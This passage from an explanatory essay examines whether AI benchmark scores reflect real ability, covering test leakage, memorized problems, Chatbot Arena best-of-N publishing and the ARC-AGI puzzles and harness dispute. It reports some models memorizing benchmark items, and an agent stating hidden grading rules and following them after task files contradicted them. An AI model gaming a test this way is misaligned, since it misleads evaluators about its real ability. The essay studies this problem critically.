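The team then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmark entries, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE lost 16.6 points, falling from 85.17 to 68.55 and from first place to last. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's model 1.5 and Hy3-preview-Base 1.3. This correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway, but it misses any leaks that the method failed to detect. The small losses show that a base model can score well without much detectable leakage.

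*Uncheatable Eval* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that overlap between test and training data affects some models more than others, and that inflated scores may still leave the models' ranking unchanged.

Three leading models also showed signs of having memorized benchmark problems. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test that asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply missing parts of multiple-choice problems. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on problems from older benchmarks. They sometimes succeeded on the new problems too, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove that a model has seen the problem.

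Agents can also pick up a test's hidden rules. An automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules missing from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 1 for its predecessor. In a melody-harmonizing task, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Standard ranges appear in music textbooks, so the model may have been making an informed guess. But when Schaeffer and Räuker, whose study *Benchleaking* partly repeated, edited task files to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the original rule.

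### Publishing only the best result

Developers can also raise a score by choosing which result to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard whose visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

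Picking the best-scoring of several versions raises the reported score even when the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. For example, if the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 2 identical models will score on average about 6 points above their true level, the best of 10 about 15 points, and the best of 27 about 20. This effect is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

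Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, so chance could easily produce a gap this size, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. In the team's simulations, the advantage grows with the number of versions, but the paper is inconsistent about its size, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

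In a separate experiment, the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This is close to what Chollet describes, since the model improved mainly at the kind of request it faced on the leaderboard. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena.

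### Famous problems as a proxy

The question of what a success shows also arises outside testing. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous open problems as a benchmark. One of them, Tao (2026), published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that it came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest problems.

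The medallists' central argument is a version of the bypass claim. They write that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights" but is only a proxy for understanding. In their version, people's understanding may be missing, rather than the machine's ability. The declaration accepts that AI can solve major problems. A proof could demonstrate great ability in a machine and still give mathematicians no new ideas. As with chess, the old link between solving problems and gaining insight came from the way people work, and nothing guaranteed that it would hold for machines.

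The declaration also makes the side-effect claim, warning that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground" and that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work. That harm could occur even if every proof were full of insight. The claim is partly a forecast, and the medallists give no figures to support it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of mathematical understanding have always changed, for example with computer-assisted proofs. Nguyen expects that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI system's output, as it already does for some human proofs. Understanding would then still come, but late, and only if people had the time and motivation to interpret the output. The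 medallists fear that the companies' race will use up that time and motivation.

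## Chollet's own benchmark as a test of the rule

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to resist shortcuts, and published it with his 2019 paper. Competitors and AI companies have since raised their scores on it and on two successors. The rule holds even for a benchmark built to resist shortcuts if their systems learned only how to score well. But if the systems gained general ability, then optimizing a score can produce it, at least when the score is well chosen.

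### How the puzzles block shortcuts

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and every black area they completely enclose turns yellow in the second. The solver has to infer the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid.

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests and explains their design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers are useless. Each puzzle gives only a handful of examples, too few for a system that learns patterns from large amounts of data. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, so knowing law or chemistry gives no advantage. Official scores come from puzzles that developers cannot see.

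### ARC-AGI-1, from program search to o3

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first formal competition. The winner solved about 20% of the private test set with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fit the examples. Like Deep Blue, the program combined search with knowledge supplied by programmers. This approach dominated for the next three years.

Language models without test-time adaptation did worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Developers had greatly increased training data and computing power between the two models, so the small gain is evidence that better text prediction did not make models flexible in every way. In the 2024 competition, entrants who let a model train further during the test reached 53.5% on the private set.

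OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, within a computing limit of $10,000. A version using 172 times as much computing scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the semi-private puzzles as a check for overfitting. Chollet called the result a surprising and important step. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so it isn't possible to tell from the score alone how much of the gain came from preparation.

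### ARC-AGI-2 and mass-produced puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 before. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, o3 scored 3%. Its skill on the first version mostly failed to carry over to the harder puzzles, but the added difficulty makes this weaker evidence of a shortcut than a drop on equally hard puzzles would be.

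*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle. The winning team, from NVIDIA, trained a small model on synthetic puzzles and let it train further during the test. A year later Yi-Chia Chen reached 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%. Faisal (2026) adds in *ARC Prize 2026* that all the winning programs can run offline, so they did not depend on a company's model over the internet.

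General-purpose models reached the same level. The best GPT-5.6 model scored 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. An ARC-AGI-2 score of about 92% could therefore come from a program built for a puzzle competition or from a model that also writes software. Another competition entry, a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small probably doesn't have much general ability.

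ARC Prize believes that developers of leading models also found a shortcut, on purpose or by accident. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the reasoning behind the correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. None of them needs to be in the private set. With enough practice puzzles, some will closely resemble each test puzzle, so the model has little left to work out. This automation makes it easy to prepare for many tasks.

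ARC Prize cites as evidence a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its color code. Gemini still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that Gemini had met ARC material in training, but much weaker evidence that it had trained on mass-produced puzzles. The color code also appears in public software and discussions, and Gemini might have solved the puzzle without knowing it.

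### ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

ARC Prize responded in March 2026 with small turn-based games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, chooses an action and sees what changes. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for the competition. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. The designers also judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

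The score depends on the number of actions, so it penalizes blind trial and error. For each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets (10/20)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. ARC Prize gives later levels more weight and caps the credit for beating the baseline.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the model's written notes between moves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. In the table, scores from before September come from the official harness of the time, which was also the same for every company. The ARC-AGI-2 column gives the best score in each OpenAI model family.

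| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, official or Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | – | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
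| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for October and November are from Faisal. ARC Prize does not name the harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it must be the adapter, since the model's Standard score is 81.2%.

Six of these models scored within 6 points of one another on ARC-AGI-2, yet their scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the shared harnesses ranged from 7.8% to 81.2%. A high score on the older puzzles was a poor guide to how well a model would handle unfamiliar games, as the shortcut rule predicts. However, part of the spread came from the harness.

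### The harness dispute

OpenAI made its case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that retains reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement because the 7.8% comes from the harder private games.

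ARC Prize wanted one plain interface to compare companies' models fairly. It also feared that scores earned with a special harness would partly reflect the intelligence of the harness's builders. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested those harnesses on other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

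A later harness, Schema, went further on the public set, scoring about 99%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to have unmodified Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. Schema also reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result, which contributed to the score.

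In response to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

OpenAI was right that the setup partly caused its model's low score. Human players could remember their earlier thoughts, so a model without that memory was taking a different test. ARC Prize was right about harnesses designed around the games, since their scores partly measure what the designers worked out. The Provider Adapter passes Chollet's test, and its near-perfect scores can't be attributed to a puzzle-specific harness. The Standard scores are still useful because they measure whether a model can choose for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions too.

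### Did GPT-6 Astra take a shortcut?

The best evidence against a shortcut is that GPT-6 Astra needed so few actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That is a demanding standard because the median covers only people who completed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

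Astra worked out unfamiliar rules quickly and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were and which actions to take in what order. This went against ARC Prize's expectation that people would keep their lead in action efficiency even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Memorized solutions would not explain this performance on private games, and neither would blind search, which uses too many moves.

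Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. A game has a clear winning condition, so a developer could generate thousands of similar ones and train on them, as with the puzzles. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but its account of Astra's results doesn't address whether OpenAI trained the model on such games. In September the individual private games were still new to Astra, but OpenAI had known for months what kind of game to expect. Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalization requires more novelty than that. The models tested in March came closer to meeting its conditions, though ARC Prize had released a preview in 2025. Those models scored below 1% with the official harness.

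Preparation may therefore explain much of the rise, but Astra still had to discover each private game's rules, and it did so in fewer moves than most people who finished. This shows a real ability to learn new games of this type. It is less clear how far this ability extends, because the games have fixed rules, no element of chance and definite endings. Astra's success on the unpublished physics problems is separate evidence that its abilities go beyond grids.

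The costs fit the side-effect claim better. Astra's 99.9% run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score counts moves but not computing, though ARC Prize publishes the cost beside the score.

### How people read the results

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) and suggested that people might eventually date AGI's arrival to GPT-6 Astra. He left users to decide whether the model meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

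ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what leading models can do, but did not call it AGI. Chollet reviewed that statement before publication. According to Faisal's summary of its December results, ARC Prize thinks ARC-AGI-3 and the year's mathematical proofs draw on the same abilities to find goals, plan, remember and explore.

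Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, also thought Astra looked like a real advance. gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a post in which he took it as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can reason with. He was much harsher about Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

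### Are the goalposts moving?

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write one definition of AGI and then argued from the more demanding terms of a bet. Chollet faces the same charge. Around the release of ARC-AGI-3, a participant in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that Chollet would respond to success by saying that companies had gamed the test and then releasing ARC-AGI-4. ARC Prize does plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but it accepted Astra's result as progress.

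This is McCorduck's old complaint that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it, a pattern researchers call the "AI effect". Chollet replied in 2019 that the critics' standard had never changed and that the programmers had done the thinking. His reply is convincing when engineers worked out the method and wrote it into the program, but less so for Astra, which found the rules of each game during the test.

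When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so its caution in September was not an excuse made up afterward. The Effective Altruism Forum post on o3 treats failure on ARC-AGI-2 as ruling out AGI and success as proving nothing, which can be a reasonable way to use a test. But the harness dispute shows that failures also need careful interpretation, because a model may fail for lack of memory between moves.

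Chollet's own forecasts make ARC-AGI-3 harder to use as a test of his rule. In February 2026 he expected the benchmark to be saturated in "about one year" and said scores would rise fast if large companies targeted it, according to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion among intenex and others. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when the test came out, he said any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI. Scores then rose from below 1% with the official harness to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter in under six months. That rise fits both forecasts, and he gave no way to tell whether it came from companies targeting the benchmark or from real progress toward AGI.

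The rule is similarly hard to refute. Chollet can say it was right if optimizing for ARC-AGI yields only a high score, and that his remedy of making generality the target worked if it yields general ability. The rule can be refuted only if it yields a prediction, made before the result, about systems whose developers optimized for a known benchmark.

One such prediction is that these systems will do badly on a new kind of task that nobody prepared them for. The March 2026 scores supported Chollet's prediction. If existing models matched people on several new benchmarks the day they were released, that would be strong evidence against him. ARC-AGI-4 will be only a partial test because it is meant to measure the ability to invent new ideas, and a model could fail at that but still be able to explore and learn.

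A training experiment would test the rule more directly. A developer could train two copies of a model, giving only one copy many ARC-like games, and then test both on private games and unrelated work. If the practiced copy did better only on the games, that would support the rule. If it also did clearly better on the unrelated work, optimizing for the benchmark would have built wider ability, contrary to Chollet's rule. If the two copies did equally well on the games, preparation could not explain the high scores.
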